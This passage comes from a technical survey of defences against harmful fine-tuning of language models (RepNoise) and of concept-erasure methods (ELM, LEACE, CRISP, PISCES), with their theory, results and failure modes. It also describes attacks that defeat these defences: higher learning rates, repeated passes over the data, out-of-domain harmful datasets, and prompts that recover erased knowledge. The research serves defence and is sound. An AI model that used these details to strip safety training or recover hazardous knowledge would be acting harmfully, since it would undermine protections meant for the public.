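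$$\max_{\theta}\;\min\{\,t : g(M^*_{\theta[t]}) > \phi\,\}$$

The result depends on the threshold $\phi$, which the paper recommends setting to the harmfulness of the original chat model before any attack. A laxer threshold would only require the defended model to be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The paper accepts this as an early research goal but not as a real defence.

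Stability means that the defended model does harmless tasks about as well as before and is no easier to jailbreak. Generalization means that the defence holds against harmful examples the defender never had. Within one domain, the defender might train on some toxic comments and the attacker on others. Generalizing across domains is much harder, since the defender might train on toxic comments while the attacker trains on harmful questions and answers.

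Trainability requires the defended model to learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as the original. The paper makes this condition optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is also safe from harmful retraining. But many people have legitimate reasons to fine-tune a model, and a defence that stopped them would give them an incentive to remove it.

### From training steps to mutual information

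To make the attack slow, one needs some account of what makes training slow. Rosati and colleagues take theirs from Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, who study how easily a network that has learned one task can learn another. Training usually estimates the slope of the loss from small random batches of data, so the weights move downhill with some random jitter. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto model this as the motion of a particle in a noisy landscape and calculate the probability that the weights go from a starting point $\theta_0$ to an endpoint $\theta^*$ in time $t^*$:

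$$p(\theta^*,t^*\mid\theta_0,0)=\underbrace{e^{-\frac{1}{2D}[U(\theta^*)-U(\theta_0)]}}_{\text{static}}\int\underbrace{e^{-\frac{1}{2D}\int_0^{t^*}\left(\frac12\lVert\dot\theta\rVert^2+V(\theta)\right)dt}}_{\text{reachability}}\,d\theta(t)$$

$U$ is the loss, and $D$ measures the jitter, which grows with the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and shrinks with the batch size. The static factor depends only on the loss at the starting and final weights. The integral sums over all paths between them, and a path counts for less the faster the weights must move and the larger $V(\theta)=\tfrac12\lVert\nabla U\rVert^2-D\,\nabla^2U$ is along it. $V$ combines the steepness of the loss with its curvature. Moving between two tasks can be hard even when their losses are similar, if no likely path connects them.

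In RepNoise, $\theta_0$ is the released model and $\theta^*$ is a model that writes harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues drop the jitter and the curvature, which leaves

$$p\approx e^{-[\mathcal L(\theta^*)-\mathcal L(\theta_0)]}\int e^{-\int_0^{t^*}\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\,dt}\,d\theta$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss on harmful text and the gradient stands for its magnitude. They acknowledge that the curvature might matter a great deal and leave it to later work.

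Their main theorem is that this probability is smallest when the released weights minimise $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information between harmful input text $X$ and the model's activations $Z$ on it. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With four equally likely texts, it is 2 bits if the activations identify the text exactly, 1 bit if they only narrow it down to two, and 0 if they are the same for every text.

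The proof has three steps:

1. A theorem by Lixu Wang and colleagues from 2021 says that as a network's prediction loss rises, the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ between its activations and the correct outputs $Y$ falls.
2. Raising the loss on harmful text is supposed to make the transition less likely, through both the static factor and the reachability factor.
3. The outputs depend on the input only through the activations, so they can't contain more information about it than the activations do: $I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z)$. This is called the data processing inequality. Minimising $I(X;Z)$ should therefore also remove what the model needs for predicting harmful text.

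The second step is doubtful. Suppose the loss on harmful text is 2 for the released model and 1 for the harmful one. The static factor in the simplified formula is then $e^{1}\approx2.7$. If the defender raises the starting loss to 4, the factor becomes $e^{3}\approx20$. This factor alone would make the transition more likely, whereas Rosati and colleagues take it to make the transition less likely.

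The defence would then have to rely on reachability. But a higher starting loss does not by itself make a path that goes straight downhill less likely. The full formula of Achille and colleagues implies that, on such a path, the reachability factor shrinks by exactly as much as the static factor grows, apart from the curvature term that the simplification discards.

The proof also treats large gradients as an obstacle for the attacker, although they normally speed up training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) finds that the loss on harmful text can still fall quickly if its gradients near the released weights remain large. Zloczower and colleagues describe RepNoise as an attempt to remove any usable signal from the harmful gradient. This is plausible, but it is a different mechanism from the one in the proof.

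The third step also has a gap. Reducing $I(X;Z)$ to zero would make the outputs independent of the input, but merely lowering it may not help. If activations contain 100 bits about a text and 5 are enough to continue it harmfully, training could remove 80 bits and leave those 5. The theorem is best read as motivation for the loss, and the evidence for RepNoise comes from its experiments.

### Why distance from noise bounds the information

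Computing $I(X;Z)$ directly is impractical because it requires the distribution of activations over all possible texts. RepNoise instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to penalise how far the activations are from a standard Gaussian $r(z)=\mathcal N(0,\mathbf I)$, a bell curve centred on zero in every dimension. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

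The reason this works in principle takes one line of algebra. Let $p(z\mid x)$ be the distribution of activations for a given text $x$ and $p(z)$ their distribution over all harmful texts. Multiplying and dividing by $p(z)$ inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,r(z)\big)=\mathbb E\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)}+\mathbb E\log\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}=I(X;Z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\Vert\,r(z)\big)$$

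The last term can't be negative, so the average distance from noise is at least as large as the mutual information. If training reduces the average distance to zero, the mutual information must also be zero.

Suppose two texts are equally likely and the activations consist of a single number, which follows a bell curve of variance 1 centred on +1 for the first text and on −1 for the second. The average KL divergence from the standard Gaussian is 0.72 bits, while the mutual information it bounds is about 0.49 bits. If both curves were centred on +1, the activations would contain no information about the text, but the average would still be 0.72 bits. The bound is exact only when the overall distribution of activations matches the noise, as *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) notes for the general case. Training can therefore keep changing activations that no longer contain any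 information about the text, but a low average does guarantee that they contain little.

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, used the same bound to train image classifiers that keep as little information as possible about each image. On handwritten digits, the error rate rose sharply once the information kept fell below $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits, the amount needed to distinguish ten digits. RepNoise tries to cause this kind of failure, but only for harmful text.

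### The full loss

The complete training objective is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary language-modelling loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. The ascent term, $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, is the language-modelling loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training makes those answers less likely, a method called gradient ascent.

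Rosati and colleagues don't rely on ascent alone, because a model can stop predicting harmful text while its earlier layers still fully encode it. An attacker then only has to reconnect the output, so the researchers apply both loss terms for harmful text at every layer. For the ascent term, they feed each layer's activations directly into the part of the model that converts final activations into token probabilities, and compute a loss from the result. They average these losses over the layers and take the logarithm, because otherwise the term can grow large enough to outweigh the others.

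The noise term uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in place of the KL divergence, because the defender has only a sample of activations and not their distribution. MMD compares two samples directly, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. It adds the average similarity among the model's activations to the average similarity among freshly drawn noise vectors, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result is about zero if both groups come from the same distribution, and positive if the activations are clustered where the noise rarely falls. Training can follow the slope of this value to bring the groups together. MMD does not inherit the guarantee above, so a good match does not necessarily remove information.

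Each harmful question appears twice in the training data, once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. The model must still understand the question to refuse it, so the algorithm masks the tokens that both versions share, mostly the question, and noises only the harmful answer. Harmfulness after the strongest of the main attacks rose from 0.12 to 0.74 without the mask, and to 0.65 without ascent at every layer.

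Without the noise term in the loss, harmfulness after the same attack was 0.71, so noising clearly adds something. Without the ascent term, the defence failed completely. Even the mildest attack raised harmfulness to 0.77, compared with 0.47 for an undefended model. This is surprising because the remaining noise term targets $I(X;Z)$, and by the theorem it should have made the attack harder. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noising alone may strip out irrelevant detail and leave compact representations that are easier to learn from. If so, reducing the information in the activations can help the attacker.

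### Results on Llama 2

The main experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat and BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset covering 14 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and animal abuse. After defending the model, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at several learning rates. A classifier then rated its answers to 300 new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

The RepNoise paper compares its method with other defences. Vaccine trains a model to refuse while perturbing its activations, in the hope that the refusals will survive later fine-tuning. Security Vectors attaches a harmful LoRA adapter during the attack, so that the model appears to have learned the harmful task already and learns little more. Security Vectors requires the defender to control the attacker's training, which is impossible for an open-weight model.

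| Defence | 1,000 samples, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 10,000 samples, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 1,000 samples, $8\times10^{-5}$ | 10,000 samples, $8\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Security Vectors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Gradient ascent only | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Ascent and stability | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
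| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RepNoise was the only defence that held in every column. After 10,000 harmful samples at the highest learning rate, it scored 0.12, against 0.73 for the undefended model. The chat model scored 0.05 before any attack, so RepNoise narrowly missed the strict threshold that Rosati and his co-authors recommended, though it easily met the looser one. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5, with similar results. The original model scored 1.2, rising to 4.3 after the attack without a defence and 1.8 with RepNoise.

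RepNoise also worked on a larger Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and on four smaller Qwen models, where no score after an attack exceeded 0.12. Some of the lowest scores come from models that broke down during the attack. When asked whether one can steal corn from the roadside, an attacked Qwen model produced incoherent text about corn, while the larger Llama model explained in normal English that stealing corn is illegal. Neither model is useful to the attacker for harmful purposes, but only the Llama model remained usable.

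#### Unseen examples

For the table above, the defender trained on the same harmful examples that the attacker later used. Rosati and colleagues call this the best case and ran two further tests. In the first, they used 5,000 examples for the defence and a different 5,000 for the attack, and harmfulness stayed between 0.08 and 0.12. In the second, they withheld five kinds of harm from the defence, including crime, violence and privacy violations, and attacked with 1,000 examples of each. The undefended model scored between 0.40 and 0.81, while the model defended with RepNoise never scored above 0.14. So RepNoise can protect against examples and kinds of harm that were not used in the defence, as long as the examples come from the same dataset.

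#### Harmless abilities and harmless training

On standard tests of ability, the defended model did almost as well as the original. Its score fell from 0.46 to 0.45 on MMLU and from 0.74 to 0.72 on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions. But it became more reluctant to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a request to define a bomb. The original model fully answered 88% of these and the defended one 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, which rose from 4% to 17%. Resistance to jailbreaks barely changed, so RepNoise would have to supplement a defence such as circuit breakers.

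To test trainability, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the original and the defended model on five tasks that turn ordinary text into structured data, such as listing a video game's title, genre and platforms from its description. The two models scored nearly the same on all five. They then ran the mildest harmful attack on each model. RepNoise still resisted it after four of the tasks, but after training on CACAPO, a set of Dutch and English news texts, harmfulness reached 0.27. Harmless fine-tuning by an honest customer might therefore weaken the defence.

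Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can make a model defended with RepNoise more harmful. After training on ten examples of a perfectly obedient assistant, harm ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 rose from 1.0 to 4.2 for the undefended model and to 3.4 for the defended one. After training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of 52,000 instructions and answers, the undefended model scored 1.7 and the defended one 2.1. Rosati and colleagues count both results as successful defences, but a rating of 3.4 still means many harmful answers, and on Alpaca the defended model did worse than the undefended one.

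### Where the defence fails

Rosati and colleagues report several ways to defeat their own method. With 10,000 samples and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, about four times the highest in the table, harmfulness reached 0.74. An attacker could raise the rate further, because the model's writing only becomes incoherent above $8\times10^{-4}$. At $8\times10^{-5}$, a second pass over the 10,000 samples was enough to defeat the method.

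At a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, RepNoise raised the amount of training needed for a successful attack by a factor of roughly ten to twenty. The undefended model reached 0.74 after 1,000 samples, while the defended one withstood one pass over 10,000 samples but gave way after two. This is a real gain in the sense of weak resistance, but each pass takes 26 minutes on average, so the successful attack still takes less than an hour. Training the defence takes almost two hours on four data-centre chips.

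The method is also very sensitive to its settings. Doubling the learning rate used to train the defence raised harmfulness after the strongest attack in the table from 0.12 to 0.74, and training the defence for two passes instead of one raised it to 0.78. Multiplying the best-performing weight by ten gave 0.38, and dividing it by ten gave 0.75. (The paper's main formula applies this weight to the ascent term, but its algorithm applies it to the noise term.) The result also depended on the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the noise. In a table of three seeds, only the one used for the main results withstood the strongest attack, although the accompanying text contradicts the table and reports a strong defence for one of the others. A developer would have to search for a setting that works and then attack the result to check it. According to Zloczower and colleagues, independent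 tests have since found that changing details such as the attack's random seed can overturn the original conclusions.

RepNoise is hard to extend because it needs paired data. Rosati and colleagues had Llama 2 write the missing refusals and kept only those that their classifier labelled safe, which left about 18,000 pairs. The number of pairs matters a lot, since harmfulness under the strongest attack reached 0.73 when the defence was trained on 1,000 pairs and 0.68 when it was trained on 2,500. The method also needs a model that already refuses harmful requests. On the version of Llama 2 without safety training, RepNoise lowered harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08, but an attack with 10,000 samples at the lowest learning rate raised it to 0.63.

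All these attacks used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to imitate example answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* cites later work by Rosati and others on attacks that reward a model for harmful answers, which existing defences also have serious difficulty stopping.

RepNoise is weakest against attacks that use data from outside its training dataset. A model defended with BeaverTails and attacked with toxic comments scored 0.63 for toxicity at the lowest learning rate, while an undefended model scored 0.40. The change of domain is large, and Rosati and colleagues don't find the failure surprising.

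A much smaller change also broke the defence. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful questions similar to those in BeaverTails, but with different sources and formatting and a few new categories, such as malware. Fine-tuning on 100 of these questions with harmful answers brought the defended model's harmfulness to 0.74. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples brought it to only 0.06, so the difference comes from the data, not the strength of the training. When Rosati and colleagues extended the defence with the other 230 HEx-PHI questions, the attack failed, with harmfulness at 0.01. A defender can evidently protect against a dataset given examples from it, but an attacker can choose the dataset after the model's release.

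## Erasure: making the model respond as if it had never known the concept

RMU and RepNoise specify what should happen to the activations on harmful text, but not what the model should write afterwards. Gandikota and colleagues think this is a mistake, because its output is then a by-product of the training, and often nonsense.

They call fluent writing about an erased concept "seamlessness". To train for it, one needs a description of how an ignorant model would write.

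### Deriving the target from Bayes' rule

ELM gets this description from the original model by using it as a classifier. Let $c_-$ be a prefix that attributes the following text to a specialist in bioweapons, and $c_+$ one that attributes it to a novice who knows nothing about them. A language model assigns a probability to any text $X$ after either prefix. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of the prefix given the text:

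$$P(c\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid c)\,P(c)}{P(X)}$$

Dividing the novice version by the expert version gives the odds that a novice wrote the text. $P(X)$ cancels, and $P(c_+)/P(c_-)$ is the same for every text, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The target is the original probability multiplied by these odds, raised to a power $\eta$ that sets the strength of the erasure:

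$$P_{\text{erased}}(X)\;\propto\;P(X)\left(\frac{P(c_+\mid X)}{P(c_-\mid X)}\right)^{\eta}\;\propto\;P(X)\left(\frac{P(X\mid c_+)}{P(X\mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

In practice, the method applies the formula to one token at a time. Suppose only three tokens could come next, and $\eta=1$:

| Next token | Original | Novice | Expert | Novice ÷ expert | Original × ratio | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
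| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The probability of token A, the expert's most likely token, falls from 0.60 to 0.09, below the novice's 0.20. The target therefore moves the original prediction away from the expert's rather than matching the novice's exactly.

Larger values of $\eta$ exaggerate this. At $\eta=2$, token C overtakes B, 0.52 to 0.48. Gandikota and colleagues settled on $\eta=500$ because lower values erased less. Taken literally, the formula then gives almost all the probability to C, which was the least likely of the three under the original model. A ratio just 1% higher than another token's multiplies a token's probability by about 145 relative to that other token. At this strength, the target depends almost entirely on which token is least typical of an expert and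 hardly at all on which would make sense next. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the erased model's text sometimes lacks coherent meaning, and suspect that the change to the probabilities may be too aggressive.

### Three loss terms, all on the output

The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_{x_F}\,\mathrm{CE}(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{erased}})+\lambda_2\,\mathbb E_{x_R}\,\mathrm{CE}(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{old}})+\lambda_3\,\mathcal L_{\text{fluency}}$$

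CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the new model's next-token probabilities match the target. In the first term, which covers the forget set, the frozen original model computes the target using the two prefixes. The new model reads the text without them, so it learns to match the target without any instruction. The second term keeps the new model's predictions on the retain set the same as the original model's.

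The fluency term exists because smaller models often wrote gibberish about the erased subject. The algorithm adds a stock reply to each prompt from the forget set, saying that the subject is harmful and that something more fun would be better. It then generates a continuation with the modified probabilities and trains the new model on that continuation.

This helps with fluency but fits awkwardly with the aim of erasure, since someone who had never heard of a subject wouldn't know it was dangerous. Asked about vaccine development, the erased Zephyr-7B replied that it "sounds too dangerous to pursue". An ELM model's answer about a viral protein drifted into a question about whether "the novice writer" really didn't know about the virus. Both replies are closer to refusal than to ignorance, although a developer could choose a different stock reply.

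None of the three terms directly constrains activations, which change only as a side effect. In Zephyr-7B, the LoRA additions are in layers 4 to 7 because earlier research had found that much factual recall happens in early and middle layers. They have rank 4, though the rank made no clear difference. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the layers in full instead, the biology score dropped to 25.4%, which is essentially chance. But MMLU fell to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% with LoRA, and the MT-Bench score fell to 3.4 out of 10, compared with 7.1.

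### How well ELM erases

To measure seamlessness, Gandikota and colleagues had each model write up to 500 tokens in reply to WMDP questions, then computed "reverse perplexity", which measures how poorly another model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicts the text. A value of 10.9 means that Llama-3.1-8B predicted each token, on average, as well as if it were choosing among about eleven equally likely ones. Gibberish scores high, but so does unusual writing, and endless repetition scores low. The ELM results for the two largest models below are from training without the fluency term.

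| Model | Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP computer security (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat version | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
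| | RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 3.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| | ELM | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | Original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 32.1 | 28.0 | 75.7 | 4.3 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM removed about as much knowledge as RMU and produced much more fluent text. On Llama-3, ELM erased far more than RMU, but the second model assigned ELM's text a lower probability than RMU's. The two Llama-3 fluency scores aren't really comparable, because RMU left much of the knowledge in place and so was less likely to produce nonsense.

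The large models lost most of their WMDP score and only about two points on MMLU, without the fluency term. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a larger model distinguishes expert from novice text more precisely, which is plausible but rests on two models. Both still scored about 32% in biology. This is better than guessing, which would score 25% on the 1,273 four-option questions, with chance variation of about 1.2 percentage points. It doesn't necessarily mean that some knowledge of the concept survived, because a general reader can also rule out implausible answers.

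ELM did less well on fiction. It lowered the Llama 2 chat model's score on multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above chance. RMU lowered the score only to 51.0%, and Eldan and Russinovich's method only to 58.6%. Gandikota and colleagues caution that a more thorough search for settings might improve RMU's result.

#### What each term contributes

Ablations on Zephyr-7B show that each term works roughly as intended. Removing the retain term lowered MMLU accuracy to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Removing the fluency term made erasure slightly stronger but raised reverse perplexity from 11.0 to 29.8, worse than with RMU.

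Another ablation replaced the Bayesian novice–expert target with random values. The biology score fell only to 57.9%, so the contrast between novice and expert matters a lot there. In computer security, the random target brought the score down to 28.7%, almost as low as the 27.2% with the full method. A low score in that subject is therefore weak evidence that the Bayesian target makes the method work, although Gandikota and colleagues report that the random target led to incoherent text.

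#### Attacks with prompts

Gandikota and colleagues also searched for strings that would make a model talk about the erased concept. The search succeeded within 200 steps on the original model but had not succeeded on the ELM models after more than 5,000.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tried a broader set of attacks, using optimised strings, multi-turn persuasion, and contexts containing related passages or solved questions. They recorded the highest score from any attack. The biology score of their ELM version of Zephyr-7B rose from 26.6% to 54.1%, not far below the original model's 65.9%, while the RMU version's score rose only from 31.7% to 36.4%. Some contexts contained solved questions from the same test, which help a lot, but RMU was given the same help. ELM's earlier success against optimised strings evidently doesn't extend to prompts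 in general.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Erasing a model's knowledge of bioweapons should leave its knowledge of ordinary microbiology intact. Gandikota and colleagues found that ELM slightly lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the parts of MMLU closest to the erased subjects, though less than RMU did. They list this loss as one of the method's limitations.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, few of them close to virology, and its biology questions are fairly broad. Diamant and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe but expert-level questions in each domain, on topics closely related to those in WMDP. The original models answered nearly all of these questions correctly.

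| Model | Domain | Original (%) | RMU (%) | ELM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Biology | 100 | 26 | 48 |
| | Computer security | 97 | 25 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B | Biology | 98 | 47 | 28 |
| | Computer security | 96 | 46 | 35 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered the MMLU score only from 58.7% to 52.8%, but it lowered the score on neighbouring biology questions from 98% to 28%. A human expert checked the computer security questions but not the biology ones. A test of 100 questions is coarse, but a 70-point drop is far too large to be noise. Which of the two methods does more damage depends on the model.

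*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also compared ELM and RMU while testing its own method. It tried 200 configurations of each and graded the fluency of their text from 0 to 2. For Llama-3.1-8B on biology, the original model scored 1.24, RMU 0.56 and ELM 0.25. Given the harmless opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the ELM model continued with "blah blah blah. I'm not going to talk about that." The biology scores contradict the claim that ELM is the more seamless method, although ELM did better than RMU on computer security, with 0.99 against 0.68.

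Both tests suggest that the target doesn't separate the dangerous part of expertise from the rest. The prefixes distinguish an expert from a novice, but an expert in bioweapons also sounds like someone who knows ordinary biology. The retain set can protect only the knowledge it contains.

### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Other methods try to find the concept inside the model and remove it. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest mathematical guarantee of these. It takes a set of activations $X$, each with a label $Z$, such as whether a biography describes a man or a woman. The aim is to edit the activations so that no linear probe can predict the label.

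A linear probe computes $b+Wx$, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation plus a constant. Belrose and colleagues say that $X$ "linearly guards" $Z$ if no such probe does better than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer:

$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(b+WX,\,Z)\;\ge\;\min_{b'}\;\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(b',\,Z)\qquad\text{for all } W,\,b$$

This has to hold for every convex loss $\mathcal L$, which includes the usual losses for training probes.

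They prove that the condition holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the label. This is because a linear probe's average output over the examples with a given label depends only on their average activation. If the average activations are the same for every label, so are the average outputs, and with a convex loss, variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss. Equivalently, every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label.

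The edit itself is a formula and needs no gradient training:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb E[X]\big)$$

In this formula, $W$ rescales the centred activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the directions that covary with the label (just one if the label has two values), and $W^+$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from $x$ removes the linear trace of the concept. Of all the affine edits that do this, this one changes the activations least on average.

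Belrose and colleagues tested it on biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model from Google. After the edit, logistic regression predicted the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how reliably the classifier identified women and men in the same profession as members of that profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084.

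Concept scrubbing removes a concept from a whole network by applying LEACE, which erases all linear information about the concept, to each layer in turn. Each edit is fitted to the activations produced after the earlier layers have been edited. When concept scrubbing removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing equally many random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model evidently relies on this information. Scrubbing with SAL, an older method that also removes all the linear information, raised the loss to 3.24, which means much of SAL's effect was damage to something else.

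#### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose the activation is a single number, equal to 0 for every harmless text and to −1, −1 and 2 for three harmful ones. Both groups average 0, so the activations linearly guard the label and LEACE has nothing to remove. But testing whether the number is zero still identifies every harmful text.

Even a linear score can carry some information here. The harmful text has the lower score in two out of three pairs of a harmful and a harmless text, so ranking the texts by score beats chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one group above another. A claim that a linear probe can't recover a concept therefore depends on how the experimenter scores the probe.

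According to Belrose and colleagues, the information that a limited family of probes can extract is a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the concept. LEACE reduces that bound to zero for linear probes, but the mutual information can still be large. The noise penalty that motivates RepNoise is an upper bound on mutual information, so reducing it to zero would remove all of that information. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can protect against all nonlinear probes without destroying the activations, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could still contain the information in encrypted form.

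According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, later methods include SPLINCE, which also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task the user cares about, and "distributional" methods, which try to make the activations fully independent of the concept.

LEACE also needs a label for every activation. Gender and parts of speech can be labeled this way, but knowledge of virology can't. Erasing the direction that separates virology text from other text might remove the model's information about whether a text concerns virology but leave many of the facts in place. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on concepts much narrower than parts of speech.

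### Suppressing the features of a concept

CRISP, a method from Ashuach and colleagues, looks for the concept among the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Shi and colleagues used to trace harmful content through the layers. The first of CRISP's two stages picks the features to suppress by running the forget set and the retain set through the model and comparing how each feature responds to the two sets.

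CRISP counts the tokens on which each feature is active in the forget set and in the retain set, and keeps the $k$ features with the largest differences. A feature active on 900 forget tokens and 100 retain tokens has a difference of 800. CRISP then adds up each feature's activation over each set separately and keeps only the features whose ratio of forget total to retain total exceeds a threshold. If the totals for this feature are 1,800 and 60, its ratio is 30. This second filter drops features that are active slightly more often on dangerous text but about as strongly on harmless text.

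In the second stage, LoRA training makes these features less active on the forget set. An additional loss term keeps the activations on the retain set close to the original ones. Another does the same at the last layer for a small set of sentences about the target subject, to preserve fluency. The autoencoder is needed only during training because the change is stored in the model's weights.

| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | WMDP (%) | Related biology in MMLU (%) | All of MMLU (%) | Fluency (0–2) |
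|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

CRISP removed the most and damaged related biology the least. The three methods were closer together on computer security, where the smaller test model, Gemma-2-2B, scored so low before erasure (33.9%) that there was little to erase. The fluency comparison may favour CRISP somewhat, because the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the sentences used in CRISP's fluency term and graded the results.

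The method depends on how well the autoencoder separates concepts. Two of the features that CRISP selected in Gemma had automatic labels about flowers and a financial crisis, but the first also responded to text about viral replication and the second to text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing such mixed features could affect harmless topics too. Ashuach and colleagues do not guarantee that the knowledge is gone, since some of it may be spread over other parts of the activations.

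### Editing the weights directly

PISCES, from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, uses similar features but requires no fine-tuning. It edits the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that earlier research had linked to the storage of facts. Such a block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,v_i$$

The block adds fixed vectors $v_i$, each a row of a weight matrix, to the activations in amounts $a_i$ that depend on the text. A single vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting it would remove more than the target concept.

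Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to break these vectors into features. To find out what a feature stands for, they compute which tokens it makes more or less likely. They select the feature if nearly all of those tokens concern the target concept and a person who inspects it agrees. They then take each vector in which a selected feature is strong, set that feature to a negative value, and put the rebuilt vector back into the model. For example, if a vector had a value of 3 for a Harry Potter feature and 2 for a boarding school feature, the edit would replace the 3 with a negative number and leave the 2 unchanged. Rebuilding a vector introduces small errors, so they don't edit vectors with only weak traces of the concept.

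They tested the method on eleven concepts, including golf, uranium and Harry Potter, by asking the model open-ended questions and having another model grade the answers. The table gives scores as a percentage of the original model's.

| Model | Method | Questions on the concept | Questions on similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
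| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

The margins of error are around three to five points in the first two columns, so PISCES and RMU are practically tied on Llama. They differed more after Gur-Arieh and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept that did not contain the answers. The Llama model edited with PISCES then reached 65.4% of the original score, against 93.2% for the one edited with RMU.

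PISCES works best when the autoencoder has a clear feature for the concept, as with golf and baseball, and worst when it doesn't, as with uranium. Across the eleven concepts, better-matching features were associated with lower accuracy on the concept after erasure (a correlation of −0.72). Erasing concepts with many features also tended to reduce the model's general ability more, probably because the autoencoder's reconstruction errors add up. Bioweapons knowledge presumably involves a great many features, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test a field that broad.

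#### Knowledge outside the feed-forward blocks

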